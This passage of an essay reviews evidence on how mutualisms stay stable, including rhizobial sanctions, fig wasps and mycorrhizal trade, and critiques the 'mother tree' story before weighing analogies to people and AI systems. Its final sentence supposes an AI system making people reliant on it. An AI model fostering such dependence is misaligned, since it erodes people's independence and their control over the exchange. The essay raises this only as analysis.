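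In 1994 Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into the theory of biological markets, in which two classes of traders each have something the other needs. Members of the same class compete by making better offers rather than by fighting, and nobody can take the goods by force. Earlier models of cooperation usually dealt with how an animal should respond to the behaviour of one partner, whereas in a market it compares the offers of several.

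In Noë and Hammerstein's model, one class offers something of fixed value and the other offers something whose value can vary. When the second class is much more numerous and comparing offers takes little effort, members of the first class do best by being choosy, which favours members of the second class that offer more. When comparing takes a lot of effort, the same outcome is possible, but a worse one is also stable, in which the first class accepts any offer and the second class offers little because a better offer would bring no extra trade.

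Market theory therefore explains the terms of an exchange as well as its survival. A partner can obtain more for the same service when it becomes scarce, and has to accept less when it becomes common. The theory does not guarantee a fair division, and a mutualism can persist while one side takes nearly all the gain. The theory no longer applies if either side can take what it wants by force.

Partner choice also depends on partners being different from one another. If every cleaner were honest, clients would gain nothing from spending time inspecting them, and selection would favour clients that took the first cleaner available. Cheaters could then spread again. A steady supply of poor partners, from mutation or immigration, may therefore help maintain partner choice.

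Another difficulty, according to *Let the right one in* (2011), is that a host has less information about a potential partner than the partner has about itself. The paper borrows a solution from economics called screening. An insurer can't see who drives carefully, but it can offer a cheap policy under which the driver pays for the first part of any damage. Careful drivers accept it and reckless ones mostly don't, so the drivers sort themselves. A host could similarly set demanding entry conditions that only useful partners can meet. This can work even where partners cannot signal their quality and the host never punishes bad behaviour. *Economic game theory mutualism and cooperation* suggests that screening may operate in cases ranging from plants that house ants to animals that house microbes.

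Legumes seem to have little ability to choose among rhizobia before the bacteria enter the root. The plant responds to a chemical signal from the bacteria, and a strain that fixes no nitrogen can still produce the signal. Fixation begins only after the nodule has formed, so the plant can respond to poor performance only once the bacteria are inside. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* uses "partner selection" for the plant's preference in forming nodules and "sanctions" for how it treats them afterwards.

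### Making bacteria cheat

A sanction is a response that lowers the fitness of a partner that gives too little. In the payoff table, a cheater saves 1 unit by not helping, so a sanction must take away more than 1 unit to leave the cheater worse off than if it had helped. In 2003, Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans sanction their partners.

Kiers and colleagues used one normally helpful strain of bacteria and forced some of them to cheat. Comparing that strain with a naturally useless one would have left a doubt, because two strains differ in many ways. The researchers replaced the air around the roots, which is normally almost four fifths nitrogen, with a mixture of oxygen and the inert gas argon. The new mixture contained only about 0.03 per cent nitrogen, which by their estimate cut fixation to about 1 per cent of its normal rate. The controls were bacteria of the same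 strain in a normal mixture of nitrogen and oxygen.

They did this at three scales. In the first experiment, they gave whole plants either argon or nitrogen, using 11 pairs. In the second, they divided the root systems of 12 plants between two chambers and gave each half a different gas. In the third, they individually enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant and exposed one to argon for ten days. The last two designs gave each plant both working and idle nodules, so it could favour one kind over the other.

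In soybean nodules, bacteria that fixed nitrogen reached larger numbers than idle bacteria at every scale, and preventing fixation cut reproductive success by about half. Bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand afterwards. If soybeans treated all nodules alike, the idle bacteria should have multiplied more, using the energy they saved.

Kiers and colleagues found that the idle bacteria probably fared worse because they received less oxygen. Within 48 hours, the idle nodules had become less permeable to oxygen, and the concentration inside them had fallen. A shortage of sugar would have raised the concentration, because bacteria with less fuel use less oxygen. A shortage of nitrogen is also an unlikely cause, since they calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have supplied enough for the bacteria in a nodule to quadruple in number over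 the ten days.

A loss of this size could strongly affect how rhizobia evolve, because most of them reproduce in plants. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. When nodules die and release their bacteria, the population in the soil can rise as much as 200-fold.

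Each nodule in the experiment held a single strain, but in the field two strains can share a nodule, and a helpful strain might then shield a cheater from sanctions. In peas, rhizobia lose the ability to reproduce once they start fixing nitrogen, so starving them affects evolution only if the sanction also reaches their undifferentiated relatives in the same nodule, which can still return to the soil.

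### Figs and their wasps

A second test is the fig and the wasp that pollinates it, the pair with which Licklider began his essay on computers. A fig is a hollow cluster of tiny flowers. A female wasp enters it, pollinates some of the flowers and lays eggs in others. Her larvae eat what would have become seeds. A wasp could save effort by laying her eggs without bringing pollen.

K. Charlotte Jandér and Edward Allen Herre studied six pairs of fig and wasp species in Panama, comparing the number of offspring left by wasps with and without pollen. In some pairs, the wasps pollinate actively, which takes time and energy. In all of these pairs, wasps without pollen left fewer offspring. In the older, passive form of the partnership, pollen sticks to the wasp and comes off inside the fig. Jandér and Herre found no sanctions against pollen-free wasps in the passive pairs, and no pollen-free wasps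 in the wild populations. Among the active pollinators, some wild wasps carried no pollen, and they were rarer where the host's sanctions were stronger.

This comparison is more informative than evidence from a single species because sanctions appear where helping takes effort and are missing where it is a by-product. It does not show how the tree sanctions the wasps. In *Host sanctions in Panamanian Ficus are likely based on selective resource allocation*, Jandér and Herre (2016) favour the explanation that a fig tree directs its resources selectively. A tree that puts less into figs with no developing seeds will also feed fewer wasp larvae in them.

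### Punishment or thrift

That explanation is close to one side of a dispute about legumes. Punishment that uses the punisher's own resources is hard to explain for the same reason as help that uses the helper's. A plant that used resources to harm a cheater would improve the soil bacteria for all its neighbours, including plants that had used none.

In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010), an economist and three biologists applied the theory of employment contracts to this problem. An employer might keep staff working by threatening to dismiss idlers, even when dismissal is expensive, or staff might work because their pay depends on how well the firm does. The paper calls the biological equivalent of the first "host sanctions" and of the second "partner fidelity feedback". In its model, costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from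 scratch. The paper also argued that published data on legumes and yuccas fitted partner fidelity feedback but not punishment. Glen Weyl, the economist, told the Harvard Gazette that they had tried to prove the sanctions theory right and had refuted it instead (*I'll get mine, Jack*, 2010).

Their argument relies on ordinary plant physiology. Plants have many similar parts, such as shoots, flowers and roots, and invest less in any part that is damaged or short of resources. A yucca, for instance, may drop a flower in which moths have laid too many eggs. This kills the larvae, but the plant might equally drop a flower damaged by something else. This response saves the plant resources, so its evolution needs no special explanation.

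Kiers and colleagues replied that many hosts house several partners at once, so simple feedback between two organisms would not be enough. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl and colleagues answered that a plant can respond separately to each nodule or flower, because each is a separate part of the plant. They noted that Kiers's group also described the host's response as an efficient way of distributing resources, with the harm to the partner as a side effect. The two groups were using different names for much the same process. Both accept that legumes impose sanctions, if a sanction is any response that lowers the fitness of a partner that gives too little.

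The remaining disagreement is about what triggers the response. The feedback theory predicts that a plant will shut down its nodules when the bacteria stop working, and also when it can get enough nitrogen from the soil, even if the bacteria are working normally. The soybean experiment showed that cheaters lose fitness, but both theories predict this, so the result cannot settle the disagreement.

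Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, compared these situations in a small relative of alfalfa. Some plants received mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen, some had normal bacteria in an argon atmosphere, and some had normal bacteria and a large dose of nitrogen fertiliser. In all three treatments, the nodules were pale and contained less sugar and less of the proteins typical of a working symbiosis. Proteins that plants use against disease increased.

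An increase in defensive proteins suggests a more hostile response than a cut in resources. Chen and colleagues also found this increase in the fertilised plants, where the bacteria had not cheated. This supports Weyl's prediction that a well-supplied plant will turn against good partners too, although Chen and colleagues call the response "sanctioning" in all three treatments. The bacteria are harmed by the loss of fitness, whichever trait causes it, but predicting whether the mutualism will last requires knowing the trigger, because a response based on the plant's needs will change when those needs change.

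### How cheaters avoid sanctions

Sanctions must also respond to small differences in how much partners contribute. Otherwise, as Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) note in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, a strain that fixes slightly less nitrogen could divert a little energy to its own reproduction and gain an advantage.

Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, tested peas with three almost identical strains. One fixed nitrogen at the full rate, another at about 67 per cent of that rate and the third at about 43 per cent. They gave the plants different combinations of the strains and measured the largest nodules after 28 days, since nodule size reflects how much carbon the plant supplies.

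The middling strain's nodules were smaller when it shared a plant with the best strain than when it was alone, but sharing with the poor strain made no significant difference. The plant was therefore responding to how a nodule compared with the others, not to whether it met a fixed standard. When Underwood and Poole split the roots between two pots with a different strain in each, the poor strain's nodules were still smaller, so the comparison extends across the whole root system.

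Under a relative standard, a poor strain can largely escape sanctions once it becomes common, because a plant with mostly poor partners cannot cut them all off without losing its nitrogen supply. Underwood and Poole varied the mixture of the best and the poor strain from 1:9 to 9:1. The poor strain's nodules grew larger as its share of the nodules increased, coming close to the size of the best strain's nodules but never quite reaching it. This escape from sanctions may explain why poor strains persist in the wild.

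Underwood and Poole considered a simpler explanation, in which a nodule that fixes more nitrogen burns more carbon and so draws more in. They think this fits poorly with earlier work. It would also mean that a strain that burned carbon to multiply would receive more carbon even if it fixed no nitrogen.

Theory gives another reason to doubt that sanctions are sufficient. *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism* treats the exchange between a plant and each of its nodules as a negotiation. A plant can reward more cooperative rhizobia better only when they also give it a good fallback in negotiations with its other nodules. It can even do worse with two strains than with either strain alone. In this model, sanctions alone never keep cooperative rhizobia in a population, because less cooperative strains always have an advantage within the population. The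 soybean result suggests that this advantage can be smaller in practice than the model implies, but that experiment compared normal bacteria with bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen, and most cheating in nature is probably less extreme.

### When mutualisms fail

If legumes support rhizobia because they need nitrogen, giving them nitrogen from another source should weaken the partnership. A field experiment in Michigan has tested this since 1989 by fertilising some plots and leaving neighbouring plots unfertilised. After 22 years, Dylan Weese and colleagues isolated rhizobia from both kinds of plot and grew legumes with them. *Long term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less cooperative mutualists* (2015) reports that plants with rhizobia from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and contained less chlorophyll.

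Weese and colleagues tested strains they could grow in the laboratory, which may not have been typical of the soil. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) returned to the plots after 33 years of fertilising and used the soil itself. They took 48 cores from six pairs of plots, mixed the soil with water and added a little to pots of young clover. None of the pots received nitrogen fertiliser, so differences in growth would reflect what was in the soil samples. Clover that received soil from the fertilised plots produced 55 per cent less biomass.

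Two changes seem to have contributed. The clover's usual partner was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil, so many plants formed no nodules. The rhizobia that did form nodules were also worse partners. They carry the genes for symbiosis on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can move between bacteria, and a low-quality type of plasmid was more than 28 times as common in nodules from the fertilised soil.

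Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to scarcer partners and half to worse ones, but the evidence for an equal split is weak. They estimated a larger effect for scarcity (0.44 standard deviations of plant growth) than for quality (0.25), and the experiment was too small to show whether the two really differed. The quality effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in that analysis, although a direct comparison did find smaller plants where the poor plasmid dominated.

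The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Fertilised plants may impose weaker sanctions, but fertiliser also helps grasses and other plants to shade the clover and crowd it out. *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment*, from the University of Illinois research institute GEMS, describes an experiment there to separate the effects of nitrogen, light and the number of legumes. The Michigan results show that a mutualism can decay within decades when its setting changes, but it is not yet known whether weaker sanctions caused the decay.

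They also don't show that the inferior rhizobia are cheaters. A cheater must gain by giving less, whereas a poor partner might have lost an ability that no longer brought any reward. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review of several kinds of mutualism, found many reports of low-quality partners but very little evidence from fitness measurements that giving less benefited any of them. Much of the theory about preventing cheating may therefore address a threat that researchers have seldom demonstrated. Alternatively, cheaters may be rare because the safeguards work.

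Evolutionary family trees provide a longer record of how mutualisms end. In 2006 Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed three ways this can happen: one partner becomes a parasite, one abandons the other and lives independently, or one dies out and leaves the other without a partner. Models had concentrated on the shift to parasitism, but Sachs and Simms found that it had happened relatively rarely, while a return to independence had occurred in many different groups.

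Megan Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, argued in 2017 that biologists had exaggerated the danger of mutualisms breaking down. *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* contrasts experiments in which changed conditions make partners less helpful with an evolutionary record in which mutualisms seldom collapse. This is a fair objection to the idea that every mutualism is about to fail. But evolutionary trees can undercount failures, because a mutualism that destroyed both partners would leave no living species to compare. The trees also describe changes over millions of years, so they may not show a decline as fast as that of the Michigan rhizobia, which took 22 years.

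Seed plants have completely lost their partnership with root fungi about 25 times, and the loss has persisted only where the plants had other root partners or had evolved another way of getting nutrients. This suggests that having an alternative to the partner threatens a long-established mutualism more than cheating does.

### The conditions for each mechanism

Rhizobia cannot learn that cheating is unprofitable. Sanctions make them more helpful only because strains differ in how much nitrogen they fix, pass the difference on to their descendants, and leave fewer descendants when plants restrict the strains that fix less. Animals such as cleaner fish can also adjust their behaviour during their lives, so partner choice can affect them within a generation. In either case, losing the exchange matters to the partner only if it needs something from it.

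| Mechanism | Why helping pays | Causal conditions | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product benefit | The act already benefits the helper | The act pays whatever the partner does, and the partner happens to gain from it | The act stops paying the helper |
| Partner fidelity | A healthier partner gives more back | The association lasts or passes to offspring; enough of the return reaches the helper instead of its rivals | Partners mix, or many unrelated strains share one host |
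| Partner choice | Partners that give more attract more trade | Several partners are available and differ in quality; comparing or screening them is cheap and reliable; neither side can take the goods by force | Alternatives are few, comparison is costly, or poor partners can pass as good ones |
| Sanctions | A partner that gives less loses more than it saves | The host can detect each partner's contribution; it controls something the partner needs; responding does not cost the host more than it gains | Poor partners are in the majority or share a nodule with good ones, or the host no longer needs the service |

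## What do mycorrhizal networks show about cooperation?

Plants have less control over the fungi on their roots than a soybean has over the bacteria in its nodules. A soybean can restrict the oxygen in a poor nodule because the bacteria inside cannot leave. But one fungus can take sugar from several plants at once, and one plant can host several fungi, so a partner that loses one source may still have another. Kiers and van der Heijden noted in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (2006) that this partnership is some 450 million years old, yet has none of the constraints that biologists thought stabilised other well-known mutualisms.

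### Two kinds of mycorrhiza

A mycorrhiza is the structure that a fungus and a root form together. In the most common kind, the arbuscular mycorrhiza, the fungus grows into the root's cells and forms tiny tree-like branches there. *Common Mycorrhizae Network* reports that around 80 per cent of land plant species have it. In an ectomycorrhiza, the fungus wraps the root tip in a sheath and grows between the cells without entering them. Fewer species have this kind, but they include the pines, firs, birches and beeches that dominate many cool forests.

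In both kinds, the fungus supplies mineral nutrients, chiefly phosphorus and nitrogen, which its threads collect from soil beyond the roots. The plant supplies carbon as sugar, and also supplies fats to arbuscular fungi. An ectomycorrhizal tree may pass 10 to 20 per cent of the carbon it captures to its fungi. When the threads of a fungus connect the roots of two or more plants, they form a mycorrhizal network.

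Popular accounts of these networks often conflate the claim that plants and fungi trade resources with the claim that trees help one another through the fungi that connect them. The evidence for trade comes largely from arbuscular fungi grown in dishes and pots, while the dispute about trees is mostly over ectomycorrhizal species in forests. Even perfect evidence of trade would not show that trees help each other, because a fungus that trades phosphorus for sugar would not obviously benefit from passing that sugar to another tree.

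### How plants and fungi trade

In 2011 Toby Kiers, who had led the soybean experiment, and colleagues tested whether either side of an arbuscular partnership favours partners that give more. For *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, they grew *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, with several species of fungus. As MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* explains, one of these species passed on phosphorus more readily than the others. The plants took in carbon dioxide labelled with carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. The researchers then extracted RNA from the roots and separated it by fungal species to see where the plants' carbon had gone. More of it had gone to the fungus that supplied more phosphorus.

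Because fungal species differ in many ways, Kiers and colleagues also used divided dishes in which they could vary what a partner had to offer. Fungal threads with access to more phosphorus received more carbon from the root, and roots with more sugar received more phosphorus from the fungus. Alastair Fitter, a biologist who was not involved in the work, told The Scientist that control in this mutualism seemed to be reciprocal and that the usual view that the plant is in charge was wrong. Discover's *The World's Biggest Market* contrasts this with the rhizobia, which cannot retaliate when a plant cuts their oxygen.

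Part of this result may have a simpler explanation, which Underwood and Poole considered for pea nodules: a better-supplied partner burns more sugar and so draws more in. The fungus that gives more would still gain, so the exchange could be just as stable in the conditions of the experiment.

Plants that share a fungus can trade with it on very unequal terms. In 2012 Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum in pairs, joined by one of two arbuscular fungi. The two plants photosynthesise by different chemical routes and so contain different proportions of carbon-13, so the researchers could work out how much of the fungus's carbon came from each. They used labelled nitrogen and phosphorus to trace the nutrients each plant received in return. Flax contributed little carbon but received up to 94 per cent of the nutrients the network delivered, depending on the fungus. Sorghum contributed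 most of the carbon and got little back.

This is hard to reconcile with a rule that plants supplying more carbon receive more nutrients. However, sorghum's growth hardly suffered, and the mixed pair produced more plant matter than the average of the two species grown separately. Sorghum may have had carbon to spare. Kiers and van der Heijden had listed the exchange of surplus resources as one of four possible explanations for the partnership's stability. A plant that gives away only what it cannot use has little to gain by cheating. Fungi do discriminate in other settings. A fungus that connects shaded and unshaded plants sends more nutrients to the unshaded ones, which have more sugar to offer, but it continues to supply the shaded ones.

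More recent work shows how a fungus finds the nutrients it trades with plants. For *A travelling-wave strategy for plant–fungal trade*, Oyarte Galvez, Bisot and colleagues (2025) built a robot that photographed up to 40 fungal networks every two hours and tracked about 500,000 tips and junctions. Each network grew from a carrot root in one half of a dish into the other half, which held phosphorus the root could not reach. The fungus spread as a wave, with fast-growing tips at the front advancing about 280 micrometres an hour (nearly 7 millimetres a day). Tips behind them filled in the space until they fused with existing threads.

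The threads stopped getting denser at about a tenth of the density reached by fungi that live without plants. The limit stayed much the same when the researchers changed the size or genetic type of the root, or replaced the root with a fatty acid that fed the fungus. A sparse network that keeps growing outward leaves behind the soil it has already depleted, so in the researchers' model it collects more phosphorus for each unit of carbon used. Oyarte Galvez and colleagues conclude that the interests of plant and fungus are "highly aligned". Here "aligned" refers to shared gains in fitness, which have little to do with AI alignment. Each dish also held only one root culture and one fungus, so the experiment shows how efficiently a fungus can supply a root, but not what happens when either could get more from another partner.

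### Do trees feed one another?

The idea that trees help each other owes most to an experiment in British Columbia by Suzanne Simard, then at the province's Ministry of Forests, and her colleagues. Earlier laboratory work had shown carbon moving from one plant to another, but *Net Transfer of Carbon between Ectomycorrhizal Tree Species in the Field* (1997) points out that nobody knew whether carbon moved both ways outdoors or whether either plant received more than it gave.

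Simard and colleagues planted paper birch and Douglas fir, which share ectomycorrhizal fungi, with western red cedar, which has arbuscular fungi and so could not join the same network. They gave birch carbon dioxide labelled with one carbon isotope and fir carbon dioxide labelled with another. They then measured each isotope in the other species and subtracted the carbon that went from fir to birch from the carbon that went from birch to fir. Fir had a net gain averaging 6 per cent of the carbon it took up by photosynthesis, and the gain was larger when the firs grew under shade cloth. Cedar served as the control, because any labelled carbon it contained must have arrived by some route other than the shared fungi. It received much less than birch and fir did from each other.

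The experiment was the first to measure net transfer in the field, but it didn't settle how the carbon travelled. Roots release sugars and carbon dioxide into the soil, and dead roots and fungal threads decay, so carbon from one plant can reach another without passing through a thread that joins them. Cedar took up 18 per cent as much of the isotope as passed between birch and fir, so some carbon had clearly taken other routes. Critics suggested in 1999 that birch and fir might also have picked up more leaked carbon than cedar because they had more fungal threads to gather it.

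*Re-examining the evidence for the mother tree hypothesis* (Henriksson, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) reviews this experiment and later ones. In a laboratory companion to the 1997 study, about 5 per cent of the captured carbon passed between birch and fir seedlings, but cutting the threads between them did not significantly reduce the transfer. A field study published in 2009 put young Douglas firs in mesh bags. Mesh with 0.5-micrometre holes kept out roots and threads, 35-micrometre mesh let single threads through, and 250-micrometre mesh let through every kind of thread but no roots. If carbon travelled along the threads, seedlings outside the finest mesh should have received the least. Henriksson and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between the mesh sizes.

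The largest reported transfer comes from a mature forest of 40-metre trees, where researchers estimated in 2016 that 40 per cent of the carbon in fine roots came from other trees. But fine roots contain a good deal of fungus, so the carbon may never have entered the tree. The study also had no comparison without fungal connections. When members of the same research group applied a similar calculation to potted seedlings, one seedling appeared to have obtained 118 per cent of its carbon from a neighbour, an impossible figure that they attributed to uneven labelling of the donor's roots. Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023), in *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees: Facts, not fantasy*, maintain that there is evidence for both the transfer and its ecological importance.

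### How the story outran the studies

Simard's 2021 memoir, *Finding the Mother Tree*, brought the subject to a wide audience. In popular retellings, old trees recognise their offspring and nurse them through the network. In 2023 the ecologists Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema compared three common claims with the field evidence. Jones had co-authored the 1997 experiment. Hoeksema doubted the evidence that trees help each other, but he had accepted the evidence for trade. When he welcomed the reciprocal-rewards study in 2011, he told reporters that it supported the idea of a "mycorrhizal market", as quoted in The Daily Star's *Trading Roots*.

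Karst and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient for the first claim, that mycorrhizal networks are widespread in forests. Few studies have mapped such networks, and finding the same fungus on two trees does not prove that an unbroken thread joins them. They also found insufficient evidence for the second claim, that resources pass through the networks and make seedlings do better, because the results varied too widely and had other explanations. They found no published, peer-reviewed field evidence for the third claim, that mature trees preferentially send resources and warning signals to their own offspring.

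They also examined how later papers cited 18 influential field studies, and found that unsupported claims about the studies had doubled in 25 years. *Where the Wood Wide Web Narrative Went Wrong* (2023), their account for general readers, gives the example of a study that mapped which trees carried the same fungus. Other papers often cite it as evidence that trees pass nutrients to each other, which the study did not investigate. This is the entrenchment that philosophers of analogy warn about, in which researchers who expect a forest to cooperate start to read a map of its fungi as evidence of sharing.

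Field studies of young trees also give little support to the mother-tree story. If old trees feed seedlings through the network, seedlings should grow better near them. Henriksson and colleagues cite Swedish data in which young pines within 5 metres of a retained old tree grew 24 per cent less than those farther away. In other forests, researchers dug trenches around young beeches and Douglas firs to cut them off from the roots of larger trees. The young trees then grew faster at the same level of light, so the older trees' roots had been holding them back. The older trees may also have been helping, since a trench cuts off both help and competition, but the competition was evidently stronger.

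Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025), in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*, reject most of these criticisms. They say they have always described several routes for carbon, including the soil, and have never denied competition. They argue that if cedar received less carbon only because it gathered less from the soil, its roots must have collected about a fifth as much as those of birch and fir, which is unlikely for seedlings of similar vigour. They object to evidence from Scandinavian pines because those pines need open ground, whereas Douglas fir in dry parts of British Columbia regenerates in the shade of its parents. They also say "mother tree" is a metaphor intended for the public, which their critics have mistaken for a hypothesis.

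The point about cedar makes the fungal route more likely in that experiment, but it doesn't explain why cutting or blocking the threads made so little difference elsewhere. The point about pines is fair, but Henriksson and colleagues also cite studies from British Columbia in which seedlings had more nitrogen in open gaps than under trees. In one of Simard's experiments there, more seedlings came up near the trees that loggers had left standing, but more seeds also fall near those trees.

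Simard and colleagues object that the citation study by Karst's group counted each year of a paper's record as a separate data point, which raised the sample from 18 to 273. This makes the upward trend less certain, but it does not affect whether a particular citation describes its source correctly. They also consider the standard of proof Karst and colleagues demand unrealistic in a living forest. They may be right, but that would be a reason to leave the question open, not to treat the existing studies as proof.

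Carbon moves between trees below ground, but nobody has shown that it moves through fungal threads in amounts that help the receiving tree. An experiment with ribwort plantain, a meadow herb, suggests how researchers could confuse the benefits of a fungus with the benefits of neighbours. For *The influence of mycorrhizal hyphal connections and neighbouring plants on Plantago lanceolata*, researchers grew plantains inside mesh cylinders and rotated some cylinders to snap the threads that crossed the mesh. Plants in the undisturbed cylinders did better, but neither the presence nor the species of neighbours outside the cylinder significantly affected the central plant's size. The threads probably helped by reaching more soil.

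### What would the fungus gain?

The puzzle about motive, in the sense of what selection would favour, was there from the start. When the 1997 results appeared, the mycorrhiza researcher David Read told *Science News* that he could see "nothing in it for the fungus", or at least no immediate gain. Strauss (1997), in *Communism in trees goes underground*, also reports Read's guess that the fungus might gain in the long term by keeping a shaded tree alive, "planning for its next meal".

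A fungus can't plan, but selection could favor fungi that keep seedlings alive if those fungi later receive enough sugar from them. This would be partner fidelity, which weakens when unrelated partners share a host, and a seedling usually hosts several fungi. A fungus would therefore have to give up very little to keep the seedling alive, or get a lot of sugar back later.

David Perry, a co-author of the 1997 study, offered another possibility: "Perhaps cooperation increases the fitness of the community." But a fungus that kept its carbon would do better than neighbours that gave carbon away, and its descendants would replace theirs. The benefit to the community could outweigh this only if whole communities competed and reproduced in a way that preserved the differences between them, and Perry's remark doesn't describe such a process.

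The chemistry also casts doubt on carbon transfer between trees through fungi. In an ectomycorrhiza, the plant's enzymes split sucrose into simpler sugars, which the fungus absorbs and quickly turns into other compounds, such as trehalose. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the fungus cannot export these compounds back to the root. It would have to convert them into simple sugars again and release them, and nobody has identified a mechanism that does this on the necessary scale. The only proven route in trees is indirect. When a fungus delivers nitrogen as amino acids, it also delivers the carbon they contain. The receiving tree gives the fungus sugar in return, so it may lose more carbon than it gains.

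A tree that gives away carbon also needs an explanation, and the obvious one is kinship. *Plant Kin Recognition Enhances Abundance of Symbiotic Microbial Partner* (File, Klironomos and colleagues, 2012) found that ragweed plants growing with siblings had larger fungal networks than those growing with strangers. If relatives share the fungus, a plant that feeds it is partly feeding its own kin. In an experiment with Douglas fir seedlings, more labelled carbon reached relatives than strangers, but only in half of the families tested, and blocking the fungal threads with fine mesh made no difference. The amounts were also too small to feed anything. Even if later work confirms that trees favour their kin, this would be an instance of Hamilton's rule, which cannot explain cooperation between people and AI systems because they are not genetically related.

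Some plants cannot survive without carbon from a network. Some woodland herbs no longer photosynthesize and, in the words of Jones and colleagues, connect to trees through fungi and "steal their sugars". Most orchids depend on fungal carbon when they germinate, because their dust-like seeds hold almost no reserves. *Mycoheterotrophic plants preferentially target arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* reports that non-photosynthetic plants in rainforests associate with the fungi that have the most connections to green plants. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that these are the only cases in which carbon from other plants has proved to be of key importance to the receiver, so the best evidence that a network can carry food from one plant to another comes from parasites.

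### Commune, market or common pasture

*Science News* reported the 1997 experiment under a headline about communism, and described trees as giving according to their abilities and receiving according to their needs. Fourteen years later, the same magazine's *Plants and fungi recognize generous trading partners* described fungi as traders. Kiers told its reporter, Milius, that this market differed from most human ones because in it "cheaters actually get punished and the good guys get rewarded".

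Both descriptions can fit the same observation. In *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019) tagged phosphorus with fluorescent particles, using one colour for a rich patch and another for a poor patch. They watched an arbuscular fungus carry phosphorus from the rich patch to the poor one. This redistribution fits the description of a commune, but Whiteside and colleagues interpret it as trade, in which the fungus moves phosphorus to where it is scarce and will bring in more carbon.

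Henriksson and several colleagues gave a less cheerful reading in an earlier paper (2021), arguing that a shared fungal network resembles a common pasture that herdsmen ruin by each adding more cattle. Suppose that ten trees feed one fungus equally and that it divides its nitrogen among them in proportion to the carbon each supplies. Each tree gets a tenth. If one tree doubles its supply, it gets two elevenths, mostly at its neighbours' expense. If all ten double their supply, each gets a tenth again, but of a smaller total, because a well-fed fungus grows and keeps more nitrogen for itself. Competition leaves the trees worse off as a group, even though every exchange is a trade.

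If the network is a commune, carbon should flow to the tree that needs it even when neither the donor nor the fungus gains, whereas in a market, nutrients should flow to whichever host offers the most carbon in return. Shaded plants get fewer nutrients than unshaded ones on the same network, which supports the market reading. Flax and sorghum fit neither reading very well, since sorghum supplied more carbon but flax received more nutrients, and nobody has shown that flax was in greater need. The model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* also complicates the market reading, because its partnership lasts without any choice of partner.

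Some reviews keep both labels. Ullah, Gao and Wu (2024), in *Common mycorrhizal network*, describe interactions around roots as "socialist" or "capitalist", and *Fungi between threat and promise*, a 2026 review, distinguishes conditions in which networks resemble one or the other. The labels are harmless as shorthand, but if "socialist" just means an even distribution and "capitalist" an uneven one, they don't explain the distribution.

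### Borrowing from economics and borrowing back

The market reading is useful in biology because Kiers and colleagues used it to decide what to measure, and their measurements could have contradicted it. Its vocabulary, however, comes from economics. Since plants and fungi have no common currency, biologists express a "price" as the amount of carbon a plant gives for a unit of phosphorus. Ronald Noë, who helped introduce market theory into biology, co-wrote Whiteside's paper, and its keywords include "economics" and "hoarding". Oyarte Galvez and colleagues describe a "supply-chain network" and end by asking whether its design could inform human supply chains.

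Someone might argue that competition would keep AI systems honest, and add that plants and fungi have relied on markets for 450 million years. The fungi add little support to this argument. Biologists took the language of markets from economists, so the fact that both fields use it is not independent evidence. Biologists have also measured exchanges in which generous partners can receive more even when neither side has foresight, contracts or courts. These measurements make the economic model a little more credible as a general account of exchange, but they don't show whether people and AI systems meet the model's conditions.

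The language of networks has also been borrowed from computing to describe nature, then applied back to computing. "Wood wide web" is a pun on the World Wide Web, and Gorzelak, Asay and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-plant communication through mycorrhizal networks mediates complex adaptive behaviour in plant communities*, compare fungal threads to social networks and neural networks. A writer who then offers the forest as a natural example of how networked intelligences cooperate is using a description that already came partly from computing. The term "mother tree" comes from the human family and implies care, which a forecast of benevolent AI needs to establish. Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Mother trees, altruistic fungi, and the perils of plant personification*, criticise such language for the harm it does to forestry. It does at least as much harm in arguments about AI, because nobody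 can check a forecast the way researchers can dig up and examine roots.

### What an argument about AI can take from forests

People arguing about AI can cite the trade between plants and fungi as proof that exchange can last without kinship or mutual understanding. They can also cite the reciprocal-rewards experiment as an example of control on both sides, which the legumes do not provide. The conditions for such control are fairly clear: each side has several possible partners, can send more to some than to others, and needs what the other supplies. One can look for these conditions in a relationship between people and AI systems, but the flax and sorghum experiment suggests that even where they hold, an exchange can continue while one party bears nearly all the burden.

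The last condition, need, is less secure than the age of the partnership suggests. Arbuscular fungi in nature depend entirely on plants for carbon, but the travelling-wave experiments show that they can grow and reproduce without a root in the laboratory if given the right fatty acid. They depend on a substance that only plants supply in the soil. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2016) uses a model to show that a partner can gain by blocking the other's independent access to resources, and that this can preserve cooperation that would otherwise collapse. The restricted partner may end up better or worse off. People might try to keep AI systems reliant on them in this way, but the model applies equally to an AI system that makes people reliant on it.

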